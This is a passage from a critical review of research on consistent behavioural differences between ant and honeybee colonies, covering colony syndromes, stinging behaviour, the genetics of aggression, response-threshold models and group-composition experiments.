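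Blight and colleagues avoided this problem by raising *A. senilis* colonies under identical conditions. They took 100 workers from each colony and scored their boldness, exploration, foraging and risk-taking. To measure risk-taking, they let the ants forage in an arena on an electric hotplate, then switched the hotplate on and counted how many ants stayed as it warmed from 46 to 60 °C. Across the 22 colonies tested in both rounds, repeatability ranged from 0.33 for boldness to 0.47 for risk-taking. These estimates are imprecise. The estimate for exploration, for example, was 0.37, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.69.

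In the first round, bold colonies also explored more, foraged more and stayed longer on the hot plate. In the second, boldness still correlated with exploration (0.70), but no longer clearly with foraging (0.34) or risk-taking (0.15). The design may account for some of these correlations. The team measured boldness as the time ants spent in a tube and exploration as the number that had come out during the same trial, so a colony that was slow to leave the tube would almost inevitably have fewer ants in the arena. Foraging and risk-taking also shared a trial, with foraging measured before the heat went on and risk-taking after. Colonies that attacked intruders more readily also explored more (0.51), which is better evidence for a syndrome because the team measured aggression in a separate test.

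The other studies differ on which traits go together, and on whether any do. Marting's *Azteca* colonies had a syndrome, the acorn ants had only a temporary one, and Menges and colleagues found no syndrome within any of their three species.

### Colonies compared with their workers

In *Behavioural syndromes at multiple scales in Myrmica ants* (2011), Chapman, Thain and colleagues looked for syndromes in workers, colonies and castes, their term for groups of workers that do different jobs. Patrollers were bolder, more aggressive and more active than the workers that tended brood or that came out to help collect food. Among patrollers, bolder ants were also more aggressive, but the brood carers showed no such link. Colonies whose workers spent more time interacting with one another also responded more boldly to an alarm.

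The same study found that colonies with aggressive patrollers tended to have aggressive brood carers. Activity, sociability and the response to alarm also matched across the two groups. Because patrollers and brood carers do such different work, this suggests that something affects the whole colony. That could still be something temporary, such as a recent disturbance to the nest, so the colonies would also need to be tested again later.

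In *M. rubra*, aggression was part of the workers' syndrome but not the colonies', which linked only activity, exploration and the straightness of the ants' paths. Maák and colleagues tested 23 colonies, too few to show whether aggression works differently in colonies and workers. Among colonies, the correlation between activity and aggression had a plausible range of −0.17 to 0.56, which includes both zero and the entire range for workers (0.19 to 0.51).

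Workers can differ consistently from one another even if their colonies don't. *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, a 2025 study, found that workers of *Ooceraea biroi* differed consistently in how they defended the colony, even though they had nearly the same age and genes and grew up in the same conditions. If every colony contained a similar mix of fierce and timid ants, the colonies would all behave alike even though their workers had personalities.

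### Do these traits help a colony?

Bold colonies had their clearest advantage in a contest over food. Blight and colleagues picked the six boldest *A. senilis* colonies and matched each, in separate contests, against two colonies drawn at random from the remaining 16. Fifty foragers from each side entered a shared arena with ten pieces of butter biscuit in the middle. The bold colonies took 7.5 pieces on average, and their opponents took 2.5. The difference is large, but it rests on only six bold colonies.

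It is much less certain that boldness leads to more deaths. The team wrote in the paper's abstract that workers in bold colonies died more often because they foraged at temperatures above their limit, but the results include no count of deaths. The team counted ants on the hot plate and inferred the deaths, and in the discussion they wrote only that such colonies "may suffer greater mortality". Asher presented this as speculation in a news story, but five years later *Regulation of Ant Foraging* listed the higher mortality as a finding. Some of the apparent risk-takers may also have been unable to leave the hot plate, because the limit of 46 °C is the temperature at which these ants can no longer move well enough to escape.

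Fire ants provide better evidence that activity can harm a colony, because Bockoven and colleagues weighed the colonies at the end. Those with more ants walking around outside at the start ended up lighter (a correlation of −0.31), and the most active were up to three times smaller than the least active. The ants outside may have dried out or worn themselves out, or too few may have been left to nurse the brood, but the study doesn't show which. Colonies that sent more ants to a cricket did collect more food, but the amount collected had no clear relation to final weight. In a laboratory with regular meals, activity outside the nest uses energy and brings in little extra food. In the field, it might make up for that energy by finding food that a quieter colony would miss.

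In *T. nylanderi*, colonies that repaired their nests more thoroughly had more brood per worker (P = 0.019), but aggression had no clear relation to brood. Good repairs might protect the brood, but Scharf's team point out that colonies with more brood could instead repair more thoroughly because they have more to lose. In the later experiment on nest walls, DiRienzo and Dornhaus found that *T. rugatulus* colonies with more brood built more substantial walls, which favours the second explanation.

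Maák and colleagues report the most detailed links between behaviour and colony success, but also the least secure. In natural meadows, colonies with more aggressive and exploratory workers produced more brood. In meadows invaded by goldenrod, brood production was linked to activity and exploration but not to aggression. This difference makes ecological sense, because nests are more crowded in natural meadows and food is further away among the goldenrod. But the study had only 12 colonies from natural meadows and 11 from invaded ones, with one brood production figure each. The analysis compared these figures with hundreds of separate worker trials, and so counted workers as if they were colonies. A second analysis correctly used colony averages, but it began with 11 explanatory variables for 23 colonies. It found that more aggressive colonies produced more new queens, which is worth testing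 in a larger sample.

The evolutionary biologist Andrew Bourke told Asher that the *A. senilis* results would be more intriguing if someone could connect them to reproductive success. The same is true of most of this work. Biscuit, body weight and brood are easier to measure than the number of daughter colonies that survive.

### How strong the evidence is

The table sorts the species by behaviour. A species can appear on both sides when studies or measurements disagree.

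| Behaviour | Lasting differences between colonies | No clear lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Building or repairing the nest | *Temnothorax nylanderi*, *Temnothorax rugatulus* | – |
| Moving nest | *Temnothorax nylanderi*, *Myrmica rubra* | – |
| Aggression to own species | *Temnothorax longispinosus*, *Myrmica rubra*, *Formica rufibarbis*, *Lasius niger*, *Tetramorium caespitum* | *Temnothorax nylanderi* |
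| Foraging at food | *Solenopsis invicta*, *Aphaenogaster senilis*, *Formica rufibarbis*, *Lasius niger* | *Formica fusca*, *Tetramorium caespitum* |
| Going out or exploring a new place | *Solenopsis invicta*, *Aphaenogaster senilis*, *Formica fusca*, *Myrmica rubra*, *Lasius niger* | – |
| Inspecting unfamiliar objects | *Solenopsis invicta* | *Temnothorax longispinosus*, *Formica fusca*, *Formica rufibarbis*, *Lasius niger*, *Tetramorium caespitum* |
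| Removing corpses | *Temnothorax nylanderi* | – |

An empty right-hand column can mean that the trait has hardly been studied. Corpse removal has one study behind it, which found a modest correlation over one week. Nest building has larger effects and two independent experiments behind it, but nobody knows whether the result would hold outside *Temnothorax*. Aggression has the broadest support, and foraging is nearly as well supported if one gives more weight to the experiments that equalised colony size.

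Every ant study in the table found at least one lasting difference between colonies, which loosely fits the common view in this field that nearly every study finds lasting differences between groups. But most of the studies measured several behaviours, which makes finding at least one difference fairly easy. With nine independent measurements and no real colony differences, there would be a 37 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. In the *F. fusca* study, the number of entries into the arena (P = 0.001) would still be significant after correcting for nine tests, but the time of the first return (P = 0.039) would not.

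Abstracts and citations also tend to omit null results, which makes colonies look much more consistent than the data show. Menges and colleagues state in their abstract that all behavioural traits differed consistently among colonies, although they found no repeatable exploration or hunger in any species. Somogyi and colleagues cite Scharf's study as evidence that colonies are consistent in four behaviours, including aggression, but the study found consistency only in the other three.

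Published repeatabilities are probably too high because samples are small, though the number of unpublished studies that found nothing is unknown. In the *A. senilis* study, an R of 0.33 just missed significance and 0.37 just reached it, so only fairly high estimates could be significant. This kind of bias probably exaggerates real consistency more than it creates false evidence of consistency. Luck and selective publication are unlikely to explain the result for nest repair (P < 0.0001) or the similarly strong differences between fire ant colonies in recruitment to food.

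Journals retracted spider papers by the behavioural ecologist Jonathan Pruitt because of problems with the data. He also co-authored the review by Jandt and colleagues and some experiments on ants, but none of the studies in the table.

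## Which traits are consistent in honeybee colonies, and are their workers consistent too?

Honeybee colonies differ consistently in how they defend the hive, forage and remove their dead, though fewer experiments support this than the equivalent claims about ants. Individual workers are also fairly consistent in whether they sting, at least over a couple of hours. In the one experiment covered here that compared variation among workers with variation among colonies, bees from the same hive differed from one another much more than the hives did.

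### Foraging, defence and removing the dead

The broadest evidence comes from Wray, Mattila and Seeley (2011), *Collective personalities in honeybee colonies are linked to colony fitness*. They measured many collective behaviours and found consistent differences between colonies in defensive response, foraging activity and undertaking, which is the removal of dead bees from the hive. According to Pinter-Wollman, all three correlated with one another across colonies. Kannan, Galizia and Nouvian (2025), *Consistency and individuality of honeybee stinging behaviour across time and social contexts*, cite the study as also linking defence to how readily colonies repair their combs.

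Mostly different bees do these jobs, so something must affect the whole colony, as with the patrollers and brood carers in *Myrmica* colonies. It might be the general readiness to act that Pinter-Wollman describes. It might also be population or health, since a hive weakened by mites may do less of everything. A correlation between counts of bees is good evidence of a behavioural syndrome only once researchers have allowed for population and health.

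Some of the traits correlated strongly with the colony's productivity and winter survival. Winter survival is a better measure of success than the biscuits and brood counts in the ant studies, since a colony that dies over the winter will never produce another swarm. But the correlation doesn't establish that the traits improve survival. Busy foraging fills the honey store, but a colony already in good condition probably also forages more and survives more often.

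Wray and Seeley, two of the same researchers, also looked for personality in swarms. When a colony divides, the departing bees cluster on a branch while scouts inspect hollow trees and advertise the good ones by dancing. The swarm flies off once enough scouts have gathered at one site. In *Consistent personality differences in house-hunting behavior but not decision speed in swarms* (2011), Wray and Seeley found that swarms differed consistently in how they searched for a home, but not in how quickly they decided. Luck may explain why swarms didn't differ consistently in speed, because a decision can't begin until a scout happens on a good hole. Or the different ways of searching may take about equally long.

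### How a colony defends itself

Defence is the honeybee trait that researchers have studied most closely in both colonies and individual workers. A few bees guard the hive entrance and release alarm pheromone when they meet an intruder. Other bees, called soldiers, respond by flying out to sting. A soldier that stings a mammal leaves her sting in its skin and dies, and the sting releases more pheromone, which recruits more soldiers. According to Kannan and colleagues, a bee becomes more likely to sting as the pheromone gets stronger, but beyond a certain concentration she becomes less likely to. This may stop the colony from wasting bees on a predator that has been stung enough.

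The evidence that honeybee colonies are consistent in their aggression is fairly good. In the hive-entrance test, colonies often keep their rank order, even though the number of stings can vary a great deal between tests because stings provoke more stings. Avalos, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic regions influencing aggressive behavior in honey bees are defined by colony allele frequencies*, tested 13 Puerto Rican colonies in two ways. They first hammered on each hive and counted the stings in patches of suede. Two weeks later they opened the hives and rated how much the bees ran about, flew up and tried to sting. The two rankings agreed somewhat better than chance (P = 0.044). The agreement was modest, but a colony had to be consistent across both methods and dates to keep its rank.

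### Bred lines, Africanized bees and the season

The largest differences in defence are between stocks. *Honey Bee Colonies (Apis mellifera L.) Perform Orientation Defensiveness That Varies among Bred Lines* (Akongte, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared five lines that the researchers had bred at isolated mating stations in South Korea. They jiggled two squares of dark suede in front of each hive, one sprayed with alarm pheromone and the other with paraffin oil, and counted the stings. Undisturbed colonies left an average of 3.9 stings in the pheromone square and 1.9 in the other. When the researchers struck the hive with a marble beforehand, the averages rose to 20.4 and 14.0. Three of the lines stung more than the other two and aimed their attacks more at the pheromone.

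The differences between lines are highly significant (P < 0.0001 for the pheromone square after a knock), but the analysis counted every trial separately, which turned 15 colonies, only three per line, into about 240 observations. The queens and drones of each line also came from a single source colony, so the experiment in effect compared five families. It is reasonable evidence that closely related colonies defend themselves alike, but we can't learn from it how much colonies within one line differ.

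Africanized bees are the best-known defensive stock. They descend from an African subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, which was brought to Brazil in 1956, escaped a year later and interbred with European bees. Zarate, Mukogawa and colleagues (2023), in *Seasonal variation in defense behavior in European and scutellata-hybrid honey bees*, collected sting rates from earlier work. The median was about 137 stings a minute across ten figures for Africanized colonies and about 24 across nine figures for European colonies. The methods varied a lot, and one European figure was 132, but differences in method alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Africanized colonies also react to weaker disturbances and send out a larger share of their workers.

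Zarate's team then followed both stocks in San Diego from May to November. In each month of testing, one researcher opened every hive on three consecutive days, waved a black leather flag over the combs, counted the stings and walked away to see how far the bees would follow. In May, the Africanized colonies stung the flag about 6 times a minute, a lower rate than most European colonies showed in the earlier studies. By October, their rate was about 66. The European colonies' rate peaked that month at about 27, and they became less inclined to chase the researcher over the season.

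The season therefore changed the Africanized colonies' sting rate elevenfold, more than the typical difference between the stocks. A beekeeper who judged a hive's ancestry by its defensiveness in May could easily get it wrong. Food may explain the change, because fewer plants flower around San Diego in autumn, and hungry colonies rob one another's honey, which makes guards more aggressive. The researchers fed the European colonies through the autumn but not the Africanized ones. They also kept the stocks in separate apiaries, because European bees become more defensive near Africanized neighbours. The stocks therefore differed in feeding and location as well as ancestry, and the team did not compare them directly.

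In the San Diego study, the proportion of African ancestry did not predict how defensive a colony was within either apiary, but the test combined six measures from at most ten colonies at a time and had almost no chance of detecting an effect. Colony identity also had no significant effect on defence among the Africanized bees, which is a bigger problem for colony personality. Only six of those colonies had complete records, so the study could have missed lasting differences. Still, it is one of the few studies to test the same hives over several months, and it provides no support for the idea that some hives of a stock stay fiercer than others.

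Larger Africanized colonies stung the flag more (P = 0.0004), but size made no clear difference among European colonies. Kannan and colleagues doubt the common belief that bigger colonies are more aggressive, and cite a 1982 field test in which more populous hives delivered fewer stings. Even when a bigger colony stings more, each bee may be less ready to attack, because the number of stings can grow more slowly than the population.

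### Testing one bee at a time

To find out whether individual bees are consistent, Kannan's team collected defensive workers from ten colonies in Konstanz, Germany, by waving a black ostrich feather at the hive entrance. They put each bee in a small round arena with a rotating dummy that had a feather on one end. A bee trying to sting curls into a U shape, bites, and presses the tip of her abdomen against the target. The dummy had no leather for the sting to lodge in, so bees could attack it and survive for more trials. Each bee had four three-minute trials, 30 to 40 minutes apart.

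Bees tested alone, without alarm pheromone, stung in 40 per cent of trials. If each of the 154 bees had the same 40 per cent chance of stinging in every trial, about 20 (0.6⁴, or 13 per cent) would never sting in four trials, and about 4 (0.4⁴, or under 3 per cent) would sting in all four. The team found far more bees in both groups, so some bees were more likely to sting than others.

They also checked whether the bees' behaviour in the first two trials predicted their behaviour in the last two. Of the bees that stung at least once in the first two trials, 75 per cent stung again in the last two, compared with 51 per cent expected by chance. Among those that did not sting in the first two, 88 per cent did not sting in the last two either, compared with 49 per cent expected by chance. In another experiment, the team sorted bees into gentle and aggressive after a single trial and regrouped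 them. The bees labelled aggressive were still more likely to sting.

Alarm pheromone had no clear effect on bees tested alone, but it made pairs more likely to attack. Each bee in a pair was less likely to sting than a bee on her own, so without pheromone a pair attacked about as often as a single bee. But when one bee in a pair stung, the other joined in more often than expected by chance. Over the four trials, the response to the pheromone faded but the response to the dummy did not.

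Neither the pheromone nor a companion made the bees noticeably less consistent. Kannan and colleagues explain this with response thresholds. A bee's response threshold is the strength of stimulus at which she begins to react, here the level of threat at which she stings. If pheromone lowers every bee's threshold and a companion raises it, the number of attacks changes, but the same bees remain the most ready to sting. Bees whose threshold is close to the level of threat posed by the dummy would be the ones that sting in some trials and not in others.

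These results fall some way short of showing that workers have personalities. All four trials took place within about two hours, and even over that time the bees' behaviour drifted. Among bees that stung in some trials but not others, behaviour differed in 51 per cent of comparisons between consecutive trials and in 60 per cent between trials further apart. The team suggests that some temporary internal state is involved, though probably not hunger, because the bees could drink as much sugar water as they liked. Bees also become steadily more aggressive with age, according to *Advancing behavioural genomics by considering timescale* (Rittschof and Hughes, 2018), so a bee that ignored the dummy might simply have been younger than the others, and might attack it a week later.

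Research on other behaviours agrees with the sting tests. Alexander Walton and Amy Toth, ecologists at Iowa State University, marked workers with paint and followed them in cages. Discover's *Honeybees Have Personalities (Sort Of)* reports that they found distinct personalities, though the cages were an artificial setting.

In Konstanz, the identity of the bee or pair accounted for five times as much of the variation in stinging as the colony it came from, so about a sixth of the stable variation was between colonies. This figure probably understates how much colonies differ in defence, because the team tested only bees that had already attacked a feather. If one hive sent out 500 defenders and another sent out 50, all equally ready to sting, the two hives would look identical in the arena, even though a beekeeper would notice the difference immediately.

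### The colony's genes and the bee's genes

Avalos and colleagues compared colonies and individual workers genetically. They worked with Puerto Rico's unusually gentle Africanized bees and moved colonies of similar size to one field station. During the hammering test, they caught soldiers as they stung. They also dusted other bees leaving the hive with talcum powder, and half an hour later caught those that returned with pollen. These foragers had presumably noticed the attack but foraged anyway. After exclusions, the team had the genomes of 177 workers from nine colonies.

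The team first compared the genomes of soldiers and foragers at about 3 million places where bees' DNA differs, and found no single variant that was clearly more common in either group. They then compared the colonies using allele frequencies. An allele is one version of a stretch of DNA, and each worker carries two copies of each stretch, so if 30 of the 40 copies in twenty workers are the same allele, its frequency in the colony is 75 per cent. The team compared these frequencies with the aggression scores of the nine colonies and found 1,172 variants with very strong associations. Estimated heritability, the share of variation that genetic differences account for, was 0.63 for colony aggression and 0.31 for whether a bee was a soldier or a forager.

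The relevant alleles were about as common in a colony's peaceful foragers as in its soldiers, even in aggressive colonies. Avalos and colleagues conclude that whether a bee stings depends more on her colony's genetic make-up than on her own genes. Sokolowski (2020), in *Honey bee colony aggression and indirect genetic effects*, explains the idea behind this, the indirect genetic effect, in which one individual's genes influence another's behaviour. For example, bees with a certain allele might release more alarm pheromone and so provoke their sisters.

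This conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because the same pattern could arise without any bee influencing another. Imagine an allele that raises a bee's chance of stinging during an attack from 1 to 3 per cent, whatever the bees around her do. It is common in colony A and rare in colony B. (The figures are invented.)

| | Colony A | Colony B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the allele | 90% | 10% |
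| Workers that sting | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Expected carriers among 10 soldiers | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Expected carriers among 10 foragers | 9.0 | 1.0 |

Colony A delivers more than twice as many stings for its size as colony B, and the allele's frequency predicts this difference perfectly. But comparing ten soldiers with ten foragers from colony A would not reveal the allele's effect, because nearly all of them carry it. The same comparison in colony B would give only a hint of the effect. A variant can therefore explain differences between colonies even though it barely distinguishes soldiers from foragers within a hive.

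The colony scores were also more reliable than the labels for single bees, because each score drew on the reactions of thousands of bees in two tests, while each bee had one yes-or-no label from one attack. A more reliable measurement will usually show higher heritability and stronger associations. Avalos and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their results, and that 177 bees are too few to detect many genes of small effect. But the most promising region of the genome didn't stand out even weakly among single bees, which supports their interpretation. Experiments in which European workers became more defensive in hives they shared with Africanized ones are better evidence that bees influence one another.

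The study also does not identify which gene is responsible. With only nine colonies, alleles on different chromosomes can rise and fall together by chance, and when the team allowed for the single strongest variant, most of the other associations largely disappeared. The team's best candidate is a region of chromosome 7 near *dpr4*, a gene that resembles a fruit-fly gene involved in sensing. Independent evidence makes this region a much stronger candidate than the other variants. An earlier study of different colonies also linked stinging to this part of the genome. In a separate sample of bees, the region showed signs of natural selection during the evolution of Puerto Rico's gentle bees, which seem to have kept a European version of it.

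The colonies' earlier surroundings could also have contributed. The colonies spent at least two weeks at the field station before testing, but a worker takes about three weeks to develop from an egg, so many of the tested bees may have begun developing at the old sites. Westwick and Rittschof cite earlier work in which bees raised in aggressive colonies became more aggressive adults than their sisters raised in docile ones. Avalos's team found that the colonies' original locations did little to explain the genetic result, but nine colonies from a handful of places are too few to rule out an effect.

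In a follow-up study, *Single cell dissection of aggression in honeybee colonies*, Traniello and colleagues (2023) examined gene activity in individual brain cells to learn how a colony's genes might affect its bees' behaviour. Genes linked to colony aggression were regulated in a more coordinated way than other genes, especially in brain regions that handle smell and vision. A colony's genetic make-up could affect how its workers perceive a threat, but this evidence is also correlational.

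Sokolowski suggests a more direct test, editing the region on chromosome 7 and building whole colonies of bees that carry the change. Editing one bee would not be enough, because colony defence depends on the genomes of many bees that react to one another. Even edited colonies could be hard to interpret, since the same genes might also change how the queen, nurses or foragers work.

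## How do differences among workers produce a colony's trait?

A colony might be aggressive because most of its workers are, because a minority of them are extremely aggressive, or because its surroundings would make any colony aggressive. Researchers can test these explanations by assembling groups from workers whose aggression they have already measured. When honeybees defend their colony, aggressive bees seem to influence the group's response more than their share of the group would predict. Mixed groups of Argentine ants behave roughly like the average of their members.

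### Three hypotheses

Pinter-Wollman proposed that colonies could differ in the average of their workers' personalities, in how the workers vary around that average, or only in external constraints on what the workers can do. Her example is the red harvester ant, whose workers wait until foragers are returning at a certain rate before they leave the nest. She uses the rate each worker waits for as a proxy for its personality, but points out that nobody had yet shown that workers follow the same rule in more than one situation.

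Suppose two colonies differ in their average worker. In one, all the workers leave the nest when at least 0.6 foragers return per second, and in the other, they all wait for 1.2. When foragers return at 0.9 per second, all the workers in the first colony leave and those in the second stay.

Colonies can also have the same average threshold but a different spread. Suppose all the workers in one colony leave to forage when foragers are returning at 0.8 per second, while in another a third leave at 0.4 and the rest at 1.0, which also averages 0.8. At a rate of 0.5, a third of the mixed colony forages and none of the uniform colony does. At 0.9, all of the uniform colony forages, but still only a third of the mixed one. The mixed colony starts earlier and builds up in steps, but neither colony is more active in general.

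Two colonies with identical workers would still behave differently if only three ants at a time could leave one nest and 13 could leave the other. In practice, the effects of such a constraint are hard to separate from the effects of differences between workers, because surroundings change workers too. Ants walk faster when they are warm, so a colony in an unusually warm nest also has unusually active workers.

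Correlations across wild colonies can't separate cause from effect, so Pinter-Wollman recommends building groups of known composition. Researchers can also remove particular workers from a colony, but they have to measure the effect quickly, because most studies that tried this found that other workers had taken over the missing ones' roles within a day. Workers may also behave differently in an artificial group than in their own colony. This matters less for honeybees, since many commercial hives are already artificial groups of randomly chosen workers with an unrelated queen.

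### The response-threshold model

The harvester ants' rule is an example of the response-threshold model. In the notation of *Ants in a Labyrinth*, a simulation of how ants divide up work, worker i acts when

S > θᵢ

where S is the strength of the stimulus and θᵢ is her own threshold. The number of workers that act is the number whose thresholds are below S. It therefore depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, and the average alone can be misleading.

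Two hypothetical colonies have 100 workers each. In colony A, every worker has a threshold of 0.5. In colony B, 50 workers have a threshold of 0.3 and 50 have one of 0.7, so the average is also 0.5. If an intruder causes an alarm of 0.4, no workers attack in A and 50 attack in B. If a more alarming intruder causes an alarm of 0.6, all 100 workers attack in A and still only 50 in B.

So far the workers have ignored one another. Now suppose that each attacker adds 0.01 to the alarm, much as a stinging bee does by releasing pheromone. With k attackers, the alarm caused by the first intruder becomes

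S = 0.4 + 0.01k

In colony B, the first 50 attackers raise the alarm to 0.9. This is above 0.7, so the other 50 join in. Colony A still does nothing, because no worker starts. The table adds three more colonies, all facing the same intruder.

| Colony | Thresholds of its 100 workers | Average threshold | Attackers if workers ignore one another | Attackers if each adds 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
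| A | 100 at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 at 0.3, 50 at 0.7 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 |
| C | 40 at 0.3, 60 at 0.7 | 0.54 | 40 | 100 |
| D | 31 at 0.3, 69 at 0.7 | 0.576 | 31 | 100 |
| E | 30 at 0.3, 70 at 0.7 | 0.58 | 30 | 30 |

Colony C's workers are harder to provoke than colony A's on average, yet all of them attack an intruder that colony A ignores. Someone who predicted the colonies' behaviour from their workers' average thresholds would wrongly expect A to be more aggressive.

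Colonies D and E differ by one worker. In E, 30 attackers raise the alarm to exactly 0.7, which isn't enough to make the other workers attack. So if colony D lost one sensitive worker, its next response would be less than a third as large. Colony B could lose 19 sensitive workers and still attack with everyone it had left. Feedback between workers can turn a small lasting difference between colonies into a large one, but it can also make a colony close to the tipping point less consistent from test to test.

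A colony's response also depends on how much each attacker adds to the alarm. The calmer half of colony B joins in only if each adds more than 0.006. Two colonies with identical thresholds could respond very differently if pheromone dispersed faster in one nest than in the other.

In many other tasks, doing the work removes the need for it. In *Ants in a Labyrinth*, an ant moves to a neighbouring square if the stimulus there exceeds her threshold, and lowers the stimulus to that threshold when she arrives. Suppose the thresholds in colonies A and B were for clearing debris. In B, the sensitive half would clean up whenever debris passed 0.3, so debris would rarely reach 0.7 and the other half would hardly ever work. In A, debris would build up to 0.5, so B would look tidier. B would look just as tidy with 20 sensitive workers, if they could keep up. If someone removed the sensitive workers,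 debris would build up until the others began cleaning, which may be one reason colonies replace missing workers so quickly.

A spread of thresholds can also help a colony choose. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* describes how this could work in *Myrmica kotokui*, an ant that nests in rotten wood in Japan. Each worker accepts an option if its value is above her threshold. Given two options, workers with very low thresholds accept both and those with very high thresholds reject both, so only workers with thresholds between the two values affect which option wins. If every threshold were 0.5, the colony would distinguish perfectly between options worth 0.4 and 0.6 but couldn't distinguish between options worth 0.6 and 0.8. In a colony with widely spread thresholds, some workers accept only the better option in each case.

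### Mixing gentle and aggressive bees

A group trait is additive if a mixed group behaves like the average of its members, weighted by the number of each type. For example, if aggression is additive, a group of half gentle and half aggressive bees will be midway in aggression between an all-gentle group and an all-aggressive one. If the mixed group is clearly more or less aggressive than that, the trait is non-additive.

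Pinter-Wollman's main example of a non-additive trait is aggression in honeybees. She reports that in a 2009 study by Paleolog, groups of half gentle and half defensive bees were as aggressive as all-defensive groups of the same size, because the most aggressive bees carried out most of the attacks. Hygiene was additive, since the number of dead brood cells a group cleared rose with its number of hygienic bees.

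The explanation for the defence result is incomplete. If only the defensive half of a mixed group attacked, and each of those bees attacked as often as usual, the group would make about half as many attacks as an all-defensive group. So either the defensive bees attacked more than usual in mixed groups, or gentle bees joined them, or the all-defensive groups held back. The last possibility is plausible because bees are known to sting less when alarm pheromone is very strong.

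The result may also depend on the breeds of bee. In the Polish experiment *Eksperymentalne kompozycje grup robotnic w rodzinie pszczelej a ich zachowania obronne* (2006), researchers set up small colonies in which 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the bees were aggressive. The aggressive bees influenced defence more than the docile ones did, but how much more depended on which breeds were mixed. The results for hygiene were also less simple than in Pinter-Wollman's summary, because the speed at which mixed colonies removed paper from the hive did not follow the proportions of the two types. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that aggressive bees have a disproportionate effect on defence, but not that a half-aggressive colony always defends itself as strongly as a fully aggressive one.

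To find out whether bees change one another's behaviour, researchers need to know which bees in a mixed colony are attacking. In *Genetic dominance and worker interactions affect honeybee colony defense*, Guzmán-Novoa and Page (1994) mixed European workers with European-Africanized hybrids in different proportions. Colonies with more hybrids defended themselves more strongly. Hybrid workers were more likely than European ones to sting a leather target, though not to guard the entrance. Living together also made European workers more defensive and hybrids less so.

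These two changes shift the colony's total in opposite directions. If they were about equal, a half-and-half colony would fall midway between the pure ones and look additive, even though every bee behaved differently than she would in a colony of her own type. So an additive result can't rule out that workers influence one another.

The timing of attacks provides more direct evidence. For *Genotypic effects of honey bee (Apis mellifera) defensive behavior* (2004), Guzmán-Novoa, Hunt and colleagues reared Africanized and European bees in shared colonies and recorded which ones stung. In the first ten seconds, 81 per cent of the bees that stung were Africanized. Over the next twenty seconds, both types were equally likely to sting. This resembles colony B, where the sensitive workers start and the others join once the alarm has risen.

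The researchers think the shift occurred because the more defensive bees lower the thresholds of the less defensive ones. When they tested each type in its own colonies, two of the three European types did not sting in any of eight trials, while all three Africanized types stung in every trial. Bees as calm as those two European types would be unlikely to account for half of the later stings unless something in the shared colony had roused them. The readiest Africanized bees might already have stung by then, which would leave the two types more evenly matched even without recruitment, but that alone probably doesn't explain the shift.

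The single-bee experiments in Konstanz seem to suggest instead that aggression is additive. According to the news report *Bees have unique personalities that determine whether they sting*, gentle bees stayed gentle when Kannan and colleagues put them among aggressive ones. Under the model, both results could be true, because two or three attackers would add only 0.02 or 0.03 to the alarm, far too little to reach a threshold of 0.7, whereas a hive can send out hundreds. A trait that is non-additive in a colony could therefore easily look additive in an arena with only a few bees.

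### Mixing Argentine ants

The most carefully controlled experiments on group composition used the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*. This invasive species spreads when small groups of workers walk to a new site, with or without a queen. As few as ten workers with a fertile queen can start a nest, so experimental groups of ten are realistic.

Hui and Pinter-Wollman (2014), in *Individual variation in exploratory behaviour improves speed and accuracy*, put each ant in a maze whose eight arms led to different kitchen spices, and counted how many spices she investigated in five minutes. They classed ants that investigated at least two as exploratory. They then formed eight groups of exploratory ants, eight of non-exploratory ants and eight with half of each. They slowly flooded each group's nest and filmed the ants for half an hour as they explored two alternatives, a bare container and a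 better one darkened with foil.

Exploratory groups investigated the maze more, and more quickly, than non-exploratory groups. They were also the only groups to visit the dark nest significantly more often than the bare one, though the result was borderline (P = 0.05). The paper's title is misleading. Having more exploratory ants improved the group's choice, but variation among the ants did not, since mixed groups chose no better than non-exploratory ones.

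To test whether the effects were additive, Hui and Pinter-Wollman paired every exploratory group with every non-exploratory group and averaged each pair to get 64 values. They found each mixed group's position among those values, averaged the eight positions, and treated the result as a P value. It was 0.45 for the amount of investigation and 0.51 for its speed, so they concluded that the effects were additive.

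This test was almost certain to find additivity. Even if seven of the mixed groups had scored below all 64 values and the eighth had scored exactly in the middle, the average position would have been about 0.06, which would still have counted as additive. It makes more sense to treat the figures as positions on a scale where simple additivity gives about 0.5. They fit additivity well on that scale, but eight groups of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate departure from it.

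In *Collective responses to heterospecifics emerge from individual differences in aggression*, Neumann and Pinter-Wollman (2019) used the same design to study aggression. They tied a worker of a native species, the odorous house ant, to a string and scored how each Argentine ant treated her, from touching her with the antennae to killing her. The differences between workers were very stable, with a repeatability of 0.86 among 18 ants tested on four consecutive days. Aggression had no clear relation to exploration (a correlation of 0.13 in 54 other ants), so a group of aggressive ants was not simply a group of explorers.

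The team then placed a strip of paper that smelled of the native ants between each group's nest and its food. Groups of ten aggressive ants stepped onto the strip from the nest nearly six times as often as groups of ten gentle ones, and spent about 9.4 times as long on it. Mixed groups spent about 6.4 times as long on the strip as gentle groups. Perfect additivity would have made this 5.2 times, but the difference could easily be chance. In eight further mixed groups, the researchers painted the two types of ant different colours and saw that the aggressive ones did more of the crossing.

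Both experiments provide good evidence that changing the members changes the group. They provide weaker evidence about how the workers' behaviour combines, because the measurements make an additive result likely. Neumann and Pinter-Wollman added up ten ants' crossings and the seconds they spent on a strip, and such a total will equal the sum of what the ants would have done separately unless they influence one another strongly. Whether the whole group moves into a nest, or whether enough ants gather to drive off a competitor, might depend on the members in a more complicated way.

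### Variation and productivity

Even if variation among workers has little effect on a colony's aggression or exploration, it could affect how well the colony does. Pinter-Wollman cites a 2011 study by Modlmeier and Foitzik in which the productivity of acorn ant colonies depended on how much their workers varied in aggression, not on their average aggression. In *Diverse societies are more productive* (2012), Modlmeier, Liebmann and Foitzik continued this work with aggression, exploration and brood care in the same species. They interpret the variation as part of division of labour, in which a colony benefits from having different workers for different jobs.

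Variation in aggression among workers could plausibly make a colony more productive, but productivity could also cause the variation. A colony that has raised a lot of brood has many young workers alongside its old ones, and age affects how aggressive an ant is. To test which causes which, researchers would have to build colonies with the same average aggression but different amounts of variation, then count their offspring.

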